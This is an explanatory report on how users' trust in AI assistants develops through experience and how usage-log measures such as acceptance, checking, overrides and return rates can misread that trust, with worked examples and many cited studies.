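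A person who cares only about average winnings would bid $0.50 times the chance of success. On that assumption, the bids imply that people put the chance of success at 54, 48 and 42 percent after seeing success rates of 90, 70 and 50 percent. A 40-point drop in the observed success rate therefore lowered their belief by 12 points, which corresponds to an S of about 23 under the rule. The true figure may be lower, because participants had to write their own prompts and some probably doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. But the result again suggests that people learn from a short record while giving a lot of weight to their prior beliefs.

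### The weight of errors

Automation researchers have long observed that people lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. They usually measure trust with a rating taken after each event. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several experiments with this result, most of which involved only a few failures.

Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, people who know that automation rarely fails should change their belief more after a failure than after a success, because the failure is more surprising. This difference is sometimes taken as a sign of bias, but it shows bias only if failures change belief more than the surprise explains. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. For equally surprising outcomes, the odds that a rating moved were 12 percent lower after a correct answer than after a wrong one. They caution that people whose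 ratings are already high have little room to raise them, which could produce the same pattern.

Whether errors or successes change trust more can depend on how confident the AI says it is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a learning model to data from people who worked with an AI that stated its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people's general trust in it changed more after an error (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a correct answer (0.29). When it was underconfident, trust changed more after a correct answer (0.51) than after an error (0.14). People seem to give most weight to outcomes that show how the stated confidence is misleading. The same error could therefore reduce trust in an assistant more if the assistant had sounded certain.

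The rule also counts every failure equally, but people care how bad each one is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI label 14 images for either a military or a social media task. Most saw a single mistake, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones.

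In a study by Anthis's team, bids were slightly lower after errors on simple diagrams ($0.23) than after errors on complex ones ($0.25), but the difference was not statistically significant. The team had expected mistakes on easy tasks to be especially damaging, since a tool that fails at something simple can look unpredictable.

### Early and late errors

Suppose a user with p0 = 0.7 and S = 10 sees fourteen outputs, one of them wrong. The error lowers the user's belief by 6.4 points (from 0.70 to 0.64) if it comes first, but by only 3.6 points (from 0.87 to 0.83) if it comes last. The belief ends at 0.83 in both cases because it depends on the number of successes and failures, not their order. An early error should therefore reduce trust more at the time than a late one, but have no greater lasting effect.

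In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested how the timing of AI errors affects trust and reliance, with 208 people who judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. These results broadly match the rule, although the rule does not predict the difference between trust and reliance.

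In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), by contrast, an early error caused a large and persistent drop in reliance, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary one. This may be because people who rely less on a system pay less attention to its later successes, so they have less chance to correct a bad first impression. The timing of the error stopped mattering when participants had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, perhaps because they could take a prediction partly into account instead of rejecting it altogether.

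Freel's team found the opposite pattern. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last. But participants rated their trust only once, right after the last image, so their trust had no chance to recover from a late mistake. Kahr's participants gave repeated judgements, which could show a recovery. Timing alone does not explain Freel's result, since trust averaged 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. The severe late mistake lowered trust most clearly in the military task, and no comparison within the social media task was significant.

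The first few scripts probably affect a new user's trust in the coding assistant more than any later ones do. It is less certain that a bad start does lasting harm, and this may depend on whether the user keeps looking at the results.

### When users never find out

The counts c and f reflect only what the user notices. When the analyst runs a script unread and nothing goes visibly wrong, she may count it as a success. Suppose the assistant gets 70 percent of billing scripts right, and a new user with p0 = 0.7 and S = 10 receives forty scripts, twelve of them wrong. If he checks every script, his belief stays at (7 + 28) ÷ 50 = 0.70, which matches the assistant's actual accuracy. If he checks a random quarter, he will find about three of the errors and might count the other thirty-seven scripts as successes. His belief then rises to (7 + 37) ÷ 50 = 0.88. If this leads him to check less, he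 will find even fewer errors.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how trust develops without feedback. Students answered thirty hard questions about physics, probability and logic. A separate group, choosing between two options, had got only 47 percent of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the student had come to rely on the assistant.

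When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the one that had always been wrong. When students did not see the answers, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent, which was not a reliable difference. Without feedback, four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong had not taught students that it was inaccurate.

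Reliance tended to be high already in the earliest conversations, and it fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. Missing feedback in these experiments mainly allowed that initial reliance to persist, whereas in the billing scripts example, unnoticed errors raise the user's belief.

Users without feedback can still compare an output with what they already believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), after people received an AI recommendation that seemed obviously wrong to them, they adjusted their own estimate on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. But in these cases the advice had contradicted an extreme view and barely changed it, so they came disproportionately from people who rarely adjusted their estimates anyway. After the analysis accounted for such differences, the effect on whether people adjusted at all was small and no longer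 significant.

Coding gives users better feedback than many other kinds of work, because a script that crashes has plainly failed. The feedback is weaker when a script runs but produces a plausible, incorrect bill. Two people who have used the same assistant for the same length of time can therefore have very different amounts of useful experience.

### Days, months and years of use

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on trust in AI last for a single session. Trust can change quickly even within one session. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay in up to thirty minutes with help from the language model GPT-4.1. Before each new request, the writers rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them. Their trust rose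 by an average of 0.111 points per turn, while their confidence in their own ability to complete the task fell by 0.115.

Individual writers differed from this average. The researchers classed 76.5 percent of them as having stable trust and 15.6 percent as having rising trust. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for the stable group. The method partly explains this difference, because a rise had to be at least two points and nobody who started at 6 or 7 could gain that much. But the difference also fits the Beta-Bernoulli rule, under which a success raises trust more in a user who expected little. Nobody told the writers how good their essays were during the task, so their trust rose based on their own impressions.

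The Copilot students then used the assistant for ten days, adding a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. Shah and colleagues asked them after the lecture and again after the project whether their trust had changed.

| Reported change in trust | After the lecture | After the ten-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| No change | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

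Falls in trust were more than twice as common after the project as after the lecture, and rises were less common. The shift was statistically significant (p = .03), but rises still slightly outnumbered falls after the project. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly again, from 3.08 to 3.15. Longer use divided the students without lowering the class's overall trust, probably because they had seen different things. Of those whose trust rose, 57 percent mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54 percent mentioned incorrect code.

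Many students also concluded that Copilot needs a competent programmer to work with it. One asked Copilot many times to find the right file, then had to find it himself. This learned trust is more specific than a single belief about accuracy, since it includes knowing which parts of a job to do oneself. However, the project was also much harder than the task in the lecture, so the comparison cannot show how much of the shift came from experience alone.

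In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. Trust was higher with the accurate model, and people's reported trust in it rose over the 20 cases. Their reliance on its advice did not decline, but the study reports no matching increase. Explanations that sounded human raised trust only when the model was accurate.

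Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, which brings together this and several related studies, concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time. First experiences can anchor behaviour, so that people rely too much or too little on a system for a while after its performance changes. People also become more tolerant of a system's errors as they grow familiar with it. We would expect this from the rule, since a belief based on many outputs should move less after one failure. But this tolerance is a problem when the errors signal that the system has got worse.

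The users with the longest experience are the logistics professionals interviewed for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025), who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They had come to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws. They also sometimes overrode decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being, so an override in a log of their work would not necessarily indicate distrust. Interviews with current users can't show how typical this growth in trust is, because people who lost trust may have stopped using the system.

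### New tasks and new versions

Learned trust carries over only partly from one situation to another. In the three-task experiment, Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis gave 4.3 points, possibly because it did less to separate the effect of the previous task from some people's habit of giving high ratings throughout.

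The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no further effect once the analysis included how accurate people believed it was. A user who misjudges an assistant's charts will therefore misjudge its billing work too. If a run of bad charts lowers the analyst's estimate of its accuracy on charts from 95 to 75 percent, we might expect her to trust it about 6 points less when she starts an unfamiliar kind of script.

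Biswas's team regards any carryover of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational, and in their experiment it was misleading, because they had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately. Outside the laboratory, some carryover is reasonable. The same model writes both the charts and the billing scripts, and if it invents column names in one, it may well do so in the other. It is hard to judge how much the tasks have in common. In the experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, operators made a similar judgement when they extended their distrust only to functions that shared a subsystem. Users of a chat window have much less information about which abilities are related.

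A model update also raises the question of how much past experience should count, even within a single task. Suppose that after an update only half of the assistant's scripts are right. The analyst, who has a belief of 0.90 with a strength of 200, sees twenty scripts from the new version, ten of them wrong. If she treats the new version as the same system, her belief falls only to 190 ÷ 220 = 0.86. If she keeps the belief of 0.90 but reduces its strength to 20, because most of her experience was with the old version, it falls to 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. The rule doesn't specify how much to discount earlier experience, because it assumes that the system's accuracy never changes.

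There is little direct evidence on what users do after an update. The closest evidence comes from the logistics professionals. Kahr and colleagues report that inconsistencies in the planning system and frequent efforts to improve it disrupted the growth of these users' trust, because the changes made the system harder to understand and control. Even an improvement can therefore reduce learned trust if it makes some of users' knowledge of the system outdated.

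## How trust becomes an action in the log

A usage log records what the analyst did with each script, and her trust in the coding assistant is only one reason she did it. Whether she reads a script before running it also depends on how much harm an error would do and how long reading it would take.

### A rule for checking

Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that an output is right, L the loss if an error passes, and k the cost of checking. Someone who skips the check can expect to lose (1 − p) × L on average. Skipping it is therefore worthwhile when

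(1 − p) × L < k

which is the same as p being above 1 − k ÷ L.

Suppose a check takes the analyst 5 minutes. She would lose 20 minutes to an error in a chart, so she needs p, the chance that the script is correct, to be above 0.75 before she runs it unread. She would lose 60 minutes to an error in a bill, so p must be above about 0.92. If she puts p at 0.85 for both scripts, she expects to lose 3 minutes by not checking the chart and 9 minutes by not checking the bill. She therefore runs the chart script unread and checks the bill script, although her belief about the assistant is the same in both cases.

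A deadline affects k. If each minute before the deadline is worth two later ones, the check counts as 10 minutes. The threshold for the billing script falls to 0.83, so she skips that check as well.

Large changes in belief can also leave no trace in the log. If good experience raises the analyst's p from 0.76 to 0.91, she still runs charts unread and reads bills. If p then rises to 0.93, she stops reading bills. Real behaviour is less abrupt, because all three quantities vary from script to script and people misjudge them.

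The rule makes several simplifying assumptions. A check always finds an error if there is one, and takes the same time whether or not there is one. The user knows L and k and can express both in minutes. L covers only the extra damage from missing the error, since she has to fix the error even if she catches it. She minds losing an hour once no more than losing a minute sixty times. She can run the script unread or read it first, but she can't write it herself.

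The assumption that a check finds every error is probably the least realistic. If a check finds only a fraction d of errors, it saves d × (1 − p) × L on average, and the user skips it when that amount is below k. If d is 0.5, the threshold for the billing script falls from 0.92 to 0.83, so a user with p = 0.85 runs it unread. People who doubt their ability to spot mistakes therefore have less reason to check, and this alone can make their checking rate low.

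The rule also treats each output separately, although the user learns something about the next output from each check. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this with game theory (Adeela Bashir is not the Bashir of the three-layer model). One simulated user checks every time until the system has behaved well for a set number of rounds in a row. After that, the user checks only occasionally, but goes back to checking every time after finding a problem. If the set number is 10 and the user later checks a fifth of outputs, the user will check about 28 of 100 good outputs, including the first ten. The drop in checking follows from experience, but its size depends on how often the user thinks checking is still worth the effort.

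### Situational trust or only situational reliance?

Whether the analyst's extra care with the bill counts as situational trust depends on the definition. Bashir and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring where monitoring is costly. Their definition is attractive because an observer can measure trust just by seeing whether someone checks. Under this definition, the analyst is also less trusting in the afternoon, whatever she believes. Hoff and Bashir's model supports the same conclusion, since it includes risk among the causes of situational trust.

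If trust is an attitude, that view still has some merit, because an attitude is more than an estimate of probability. The analyst may feel uneasy about a billing script even though she thinks it is as likely to be right as the chart script.

But she would probably also read a billing script more carefully than a chart script if she had written both herself. That would not mean she trusts herself less on the billing script, because the larger loss is enough to explain the extra care, and L is in the rule separately from p. A shift that comes only from L or k is therefore better called situational reliance. To call it situational trust, a researcher needs separate evidence that the user's attitude changed.

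That evidence could come from asking her, just before she decides whether to check the script, how likely it is to be right and how comfortable she would be running it. If both answers are the same for the chart and the bill, only her reliance has changed. If her estimate that the script is right falls from 0.85 for the chart to 0.75 for the bill, and she learned nothing new about the assistant in between, her situational trust has fallen too.

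### What each action measures

The table uses the analyst's week of forty scripts again (ten checked and run, twenty-four run unread, six thrown away), with some invented details added. She edited four of the scripts she had checked and wrote her own versions of two she had thrown away. She stopped three runs and restarted them. For certain totals, she wrote down her own estimate before asking the assistant. The assistant's answer differed from hers five times, and she adopted it in three of those cases.

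| Action | Formula | The analyst's week |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Outputs the user acted on ÷ outputs received | 34 ÷ 40 = 85% |
| Checking | Outputs the user verified before acting ÷ outputs received | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |
| Unchecked acceptance | Outputs the user acted on without verifying ÷ outputs received | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| Editing | Accepted outputs the user changed first ÷ accepted outputs | 4 ÷ 34 = 12% |
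| Override | Outputs the user replaced with their own ÷ outputs they could have replaced | 2 ÷ 40 = 5% |
| Interruption | Runs the user stopped ÷ runs started | 3 ÷ 43 = 7% |
| Switching after disagreement | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the user's first answer differed | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Scope | Jobs the user handed over ÷ jobs they could have handed over | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |

Acceptance depends on how good the output is, how much work the alternative would take, and who asks for output in the first place. In the negotiation game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players could ask an AI adviser to propose a trade. Those who asked sent 70.6 percent of its offers unchanged and modified the rest. This figure excludes turns in which players chose not to ask, which probably include many of the turns in which they trusted the AI least. Players who reported more trust before the game used the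 AI more, but the correlation was only about 0.25, which accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in use. Acceptance figures can also miss what happens later. If the analyst pastes a script into another program and deletes it the next day, the log still shows it as accepted.

Checking reflects trust more closely than acceptance does, but it also depends strongly on k. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything produced by their AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves). Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. Someone who relies on such a tool may open few outputs and still supervise the agents reasonably well.

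Many other checks happen outside the tool. The analyst can compare a bill with last month's, run the script on test data in another program, or ask a colleague to look at it. The assistant's log contains none of these checks, so her checking rate looks too low. Counting every file she opens as a check can overstate the rate, because she may open a file without reading it.

A user may also leave an agent's work unchecked because time ran out. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend thirty minutes on a data-science task with a coding agent. One of the experts handed the work to three subordinate agents, did not look at their intermediate reasoning, and had no time left to review the result.

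Editing can be measured as yes or no, as in the table, or by how much text changed. A common measure of the amount is the normalised Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text. If the analyst corrects a tax rate from 0.05 to 0.06 in a script of 2,000 characters, the distance is 0.0005, although the correction changes every bill. Renaming the variables to suit her taste may produce a large distance without changing any bills.

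*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) shows the same problem in real work. It studied security analysts who investigate alerts about possible attacks using an AI companion that drafts their reports and can recommend an action. Analysts who deleted the recommended action kept a median of 94.2 percent of the draft, compared with 97.2 percent for those who left it in. A measure of reused text would hardly distinguish analysts who rejected the AI's main conclusion from those who accepted it.

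An override rate should be calculated only from cases in which the user had something to override. When the companion classified an alert as harmless, it recommended nothing, so the security analysts had no recommendation to strike out. If an AI recommends action on 20 of 100 alerts and the user rejects five of those recommendations, the override rate is 5 percent of all alerts but 25 percent of recommendations. If the AI flagged fewer alerts, the first figure would fall even if the user's trust stayed the same.

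Uncertain verdicts can also distort the count of overrides. The companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless and left 12 uncertain. A program that compares the companion's verdicts with the final ones would count the 26 as overrides, although the companion had left the decision to the analysts. An override log also doesn't record the reason for each override, which may be something other than distrust, such as the logistics professionals' concern for their colleagues.

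How often a person interrupts an agent depends on how they supervise it, so an interruption doesn't necessarily indicate distrust. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of that coding agent let it work for long periods instead of approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Suppose a newcomer approves the agent's steps one at a time and rejects two out of twenty, while an experienced user lets it work through twenty steps without approval and stops it twice. Both have intervened twice, but only the experienced user has interrupted the agent. A forty-minute run also offers more occasions to interrupt than a two-minute run.

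Product design also changes these counts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes having users approve a whole plan instead of each step, which reduces the number of approvals without increasing users' trust. Some logs also can't be used to reconstruct a sequence of actions. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, but it can only analyse actions in isolation when other companies' products use its models. No log records why a user acted. She may stop a run because she has seen an error or because she has remembered something she forgot to ask for.

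Switching after disagreement measures the AI's influence more directly, because the user has already answered when the advice arrives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design to compare participants from the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and then confirmed or revised their answer. Because the source varied, the experiment could separate willingness to follow AI from willingness to take any advice.

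The switch rate still depends heavily on the user's own skill. Suppose an AI answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. An expert who gets 90 percent right will disagree with it on 26 percent of questions, and the AI will be right in only 31 percent of those cases. A novice who gets 60 percent right will disagree on 44 percent of questions, and the AI will be right in 73 percent of those. Both may correctly believe that the AI is 80 percent accurate, but the expert should seldom switch and the novice usually should. The larger practical problem is that few everyday tools collect the user's answer first, so most logs don't show whether the user initially disagreed with the AI.

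Scope can be a count of jobs or a level of control. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked people whether they would consult an AI adviser, let it draft a message for them to review, or let it act on their behalf. Each step gives the AI more control, but the steps also differ in L, since a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. A count of jobs has a different weakness, because the log omits jobs the user never brought to the tool. The analyst's total of fifty jobs that week would have to come from another source.

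The effect of expertise on scope depends on what the researcher counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. Ma and colleagues found that experts more often divided the task into parts and steered the agent, while novices more often left substantive decisions to it. Both findings can hold if experts hand over more of the work but keep more of the decisions. For example, an analyst can specify precisely how a billing script should work and then leave the assistant to write a lot of code.

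### Agreement is not reliance

A user can agree with an AI without relying on it. If 80 percent of analysts would choose a certain method anyway and the AI recommends that method, 80 percent will agree with it even if nobody reads the recommendation. Agreement is just as ambiguous when the AI is always right, which is why *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) included emails that the agent had misjudged. To measure influence, a researcher has to know what the same people would have done if the AI had advised something else.

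Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin estimated this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an expert who works with an agent still makes the decisions that matter while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. The 50 participants were professionals who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data. Each used Claude Code to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it.

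To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, though an effect as large as the one they found is unlikely to depend on the plan's details.

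The analysts chose the answer that the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be chance. The trial's main measure was the flip rate. For each choice, call the two answers A and B:

flip rate = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

Suppose 90 percent of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 18 percent choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The flip rate is 72 percentage points. The share of analysts who choose the option the agent favours is 90 percent in the first group and 82 percent in the second, or 86 percent on average. These group figures are invented, but the trial's average flip rate over the four choices was 72 points.

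The flip rate excludes agreement that would have happened anyway. If no analyst chose an answer to defy the agent, the agent's preference determined 72 percent of the choices. The other 28 percent would have been the same whichever side the agent took. A coin flip decided the agent's side, so it matched the analyst's choice in half of those cases, adding 14 percentage points and bringing total agreement to 86 percent.

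Herdağdelen and colleagues also found that analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to change it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. This difference is a stricter version of the switch rate because it subtracts the changes that occur even when the agent agrees.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect (17 points, p = .069). But the agent had already influenced the analysis behind that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A log of final decisions could therefore show an analyst rejecting the agent's recommendation even though the agent's earlier advice had largely determined the result.

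*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that how much participants deferred to the agent did not reliably vary with their stated trust in AI, research experience, self-rated expertise or education. The trial had 50 participants, most of whom followed the agent nearly every time, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Research experience is also different from experience with the agent, so the result leaves open whether learned trust makes people more deferential.

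The analysts could have deferred to the agent without trusting it much. Both answers to each choice were defensible, so an analyst had little to lose by accepting the agent's. If she estimates that a poor choice would lose her 6 minutes and that thinking it through would take 5, then under the rule she should accept the agent's answer whenever p is above 0.17. Some analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, and others may only have wanted to save time.

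Asking the analysts would not have settled this either. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that people's reports of their reliance on AI give an incomplete picture of its influence.

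### When trust and behaviour part

In Ma's study, too, the professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. Those who trusted AI more beforehand felt more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better. The least trusting participant, a designer with little data-science expertise, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She used the agent and finished 63 percent of the required work.

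An experiment can also lower trust without changing behaviour. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface that divides an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. It also marks claims that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with PaperTrail and with an ordinary interface that only cited sources. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but their reliance, measured by the Levenshtein distance between the AI's text and the edited version, did not measurably change.

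The decision rule allows for this, because if the interface lowered a researcher's p from 0.95 to 0.80 and the threshold was 0.75, keeping the text was still worthwhile. Martin-Boyle and colleagues give a similar explanation, that people kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a mentally taxing task. The interface may also have raised k, since participants found the extra information cluttered and had limited time. But 26 people are too few to rule out a small change in reliance, and edit distance would barely change if a researcher read more carefully and then corrected one important word.

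A person's early behaviour may still predict their later behaviour better than a questionnaire does. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed three earlier experiments in which people searched buildings and received recommendations from a robot. They compared how well a 12-item questionnaire about disposition to trust, and whether the person had followed the first recommendation, each predicted how often that person would follow later ones.

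In the first experiment, the first choice improved predictions for the other 23 buildings (p = .001), while the questionnaire did not (p = .363). In the second, the first choice again predicted better than the questionnaire, though neither explained much. In the third, people who followed the first recommendation followed nearly 12 percentage points more of the later ones than people who did not. The questionnaire predicted compliance in the wrong direction in that experiment, as compliance was about 5 points lower for each additional point of trust.

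Gurney and colleagues suggest that early behaviour may reflect a person's real disposition to trust more accurately than the questionnaire does. But the comparison put the questionnaire at a disadvantage, because it was designed for online shopping and measures trust in general, not trust in a particular robot. In contrast, a person's first choice reflects how they see the risk, the effort and their own ability in that task, and most of this will be the same at the next building. Gurney and colleagues also note that past behaviour predicts future behaviour best over a short period, when the decisions are similar and the person has not changed. The analyst's first week of charts might predict her second week quite well, but would predict her first billing run much less well.

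## Why repeated use is weak evidence of trust

How often someone returns to a tool is the easiest figure to take from a usage log, but it is weak evidence of trust. Although people tend to avoid tools they distrust, many can't, and others return for reasons that have little to do with trust. The more users return despite distrusting the tool, the weaker a return is as evidence of trust.

### The evidence in a return

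Suppose half of a company's staff trust its coding assistant and half don't. In any given week, 90 percent of the trusting users return to it. So do 75 percent of the distrusting users, mostly because their employer requires it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that someone who returned this week trusts the assistant:

(0.90 × 0.50) ÷ (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.50) = 0.55

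One return raises the estimated probability that a user trusts the AI from 50 to only about 55 percent. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the return rate of trusting users divided by that of distrusting users, here 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. At a ratio of 1, a return would carry no information. A missed week is stronger evidence because only 10 percent of trusting users stay away, compared with 25 percent of distrusting users. One absence therefore lowers the probability from 50 to 29 percent.

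Ten returns in a row are weaker evidence of trust than ten independent returns would be, because they share a cause. An employer who required the assistant in the first week probably still requires it in the tenth. If the returns were independent, the ratio would be 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and the belief would reach 86 percent.

Suppose the employer has two groups of 100 users, one that trusts the assistant and one that distrusts it. In each group, 70 users are required to use the assistant and return every week, while the other 30 choose whether to use it. In any one week, 20 of the 30 who have a choice return in the group that trusts the assistant, but only 5 of the 30 do in the group that distrusts it. The weekly return rates are therefore 90 percent for users who trust the assistant and 75 percent for those who distrust it.

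| What we observe | Trusting users who fit, of 100 | Distrusting users who fit, of 100 | Chance that such a user trusts the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One return | 90 | 75 | 55% |
| Ten returns, if the same free users come back every week | 90 | 75 | 55% |
| Ten returns, if free users decide afresh each week | 70.5 | 70.0 | 50% |
| Ten returns, if every return were independent | 34.9 | 5.6 | 86% |

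If people who are free to stop using an assistant decide anew each week, hardly any of them will return ten weeks in a row. Someone who does is almost certainly required to use it, and such people are equally common among those who trust the assistant and those who don't. Ten straight returns are therefore weaker evidence of trust than a single return. Real users probably fall somewhere between this case and the one in which the same people always come back, and in both cases the last nine returns add no evidence of trust.

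### Returns and the two kinds of trust

A return count is even less useful for telling learned trust from situational trust. Suppose the analyst has opened her coding assistant every working day for eight months. She may expect more of it than she did at first because it has written many good scripts for her. Or she may expect no more than on her first day, but feel comfortable using it because her work consists of low-risk charts. Either way, the log records one session per working day. If both explanations predict the same return rate, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no number of returns can favour one over the other.

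The count loses this information because it adds up sessions across all tasks without recording what happened in them. A full log might show that she stopped bringing billing scripts to the assistant the day after one of them failed. The total would still be 170 sessions if she had stopped the day before the failure.

If use is counted in messages instead of sessions, a higher count can indicate less trust. An analyst who doubts an answer may send three more messages asking the assistant to explain or correct it, while one who trusts the answer sends none.

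### Rising use and falling trust

Use and trust can also move in opposite directions across a whole profession. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 people in 2025, and its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that adoption of AI tools kept rising while trust in their output fell. The share of respondents using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76 to 84 percent in a year, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31 to 46 percent, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

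Respondents choose whether to take the survey each year, and it does not follow the same people over time. Some of the added distrust may therefore come from sceptics who had only recently started using AI, not from long-standing users changing their minds. The available answers also changed. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that trust in accuracy among students fell from 49 to 37 percent, but cautions that a neutral answer added in 2025 redistributed the responses. However, a neutral answer should draw people away from both trust and distrust, so it can't easily explain why distrust grew.

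Most of the apparent jump in trust in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) probably comes from new wording. The share with some level of trust in AI output was more than 87 percent, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but the 2026 survey offered different answers. The 87 percent includes the 48 percent who trust output when they can easily verify it and the 16 percent who trust it for low-risk tasks only. Just 7 percent trust it for many tasks including important decisions. The question about whether respondents view AI tools favourably changed less, and the favourable share rose only from 60 to 62 percent.

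Surveys of other workers are less clear. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption in the Workplace Accelerates, but Trust Gap Remains* (2026) reports that the share of American workers who use generative AI professionally rose from 46 to 62 percent in a year, but that their confidence did not keep pace. Trust may still have risen slowly, but the usage figures alone from any of these surveys are not enough to tell whether it was rising, falling or unchanged.

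### Employer requirements

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a large medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more people tried the assistant for the first time. But monthly counts bunched at 200, as they would if people stopped once they had met the target, and 31 percent of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

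The company then lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had changed with those that had not. They estimate that the lower target cut the number of queries by 30 percent, and that repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent.

A dashboard at this company would have shown use rising steeply and then falling by almost a third, but both changes could have happened without any change in anyone's trust. Even at the high target, 200 queries from someone who needed the assistant would have counted the same as 200 from someone typing the same question repeatedly to fill a quota.

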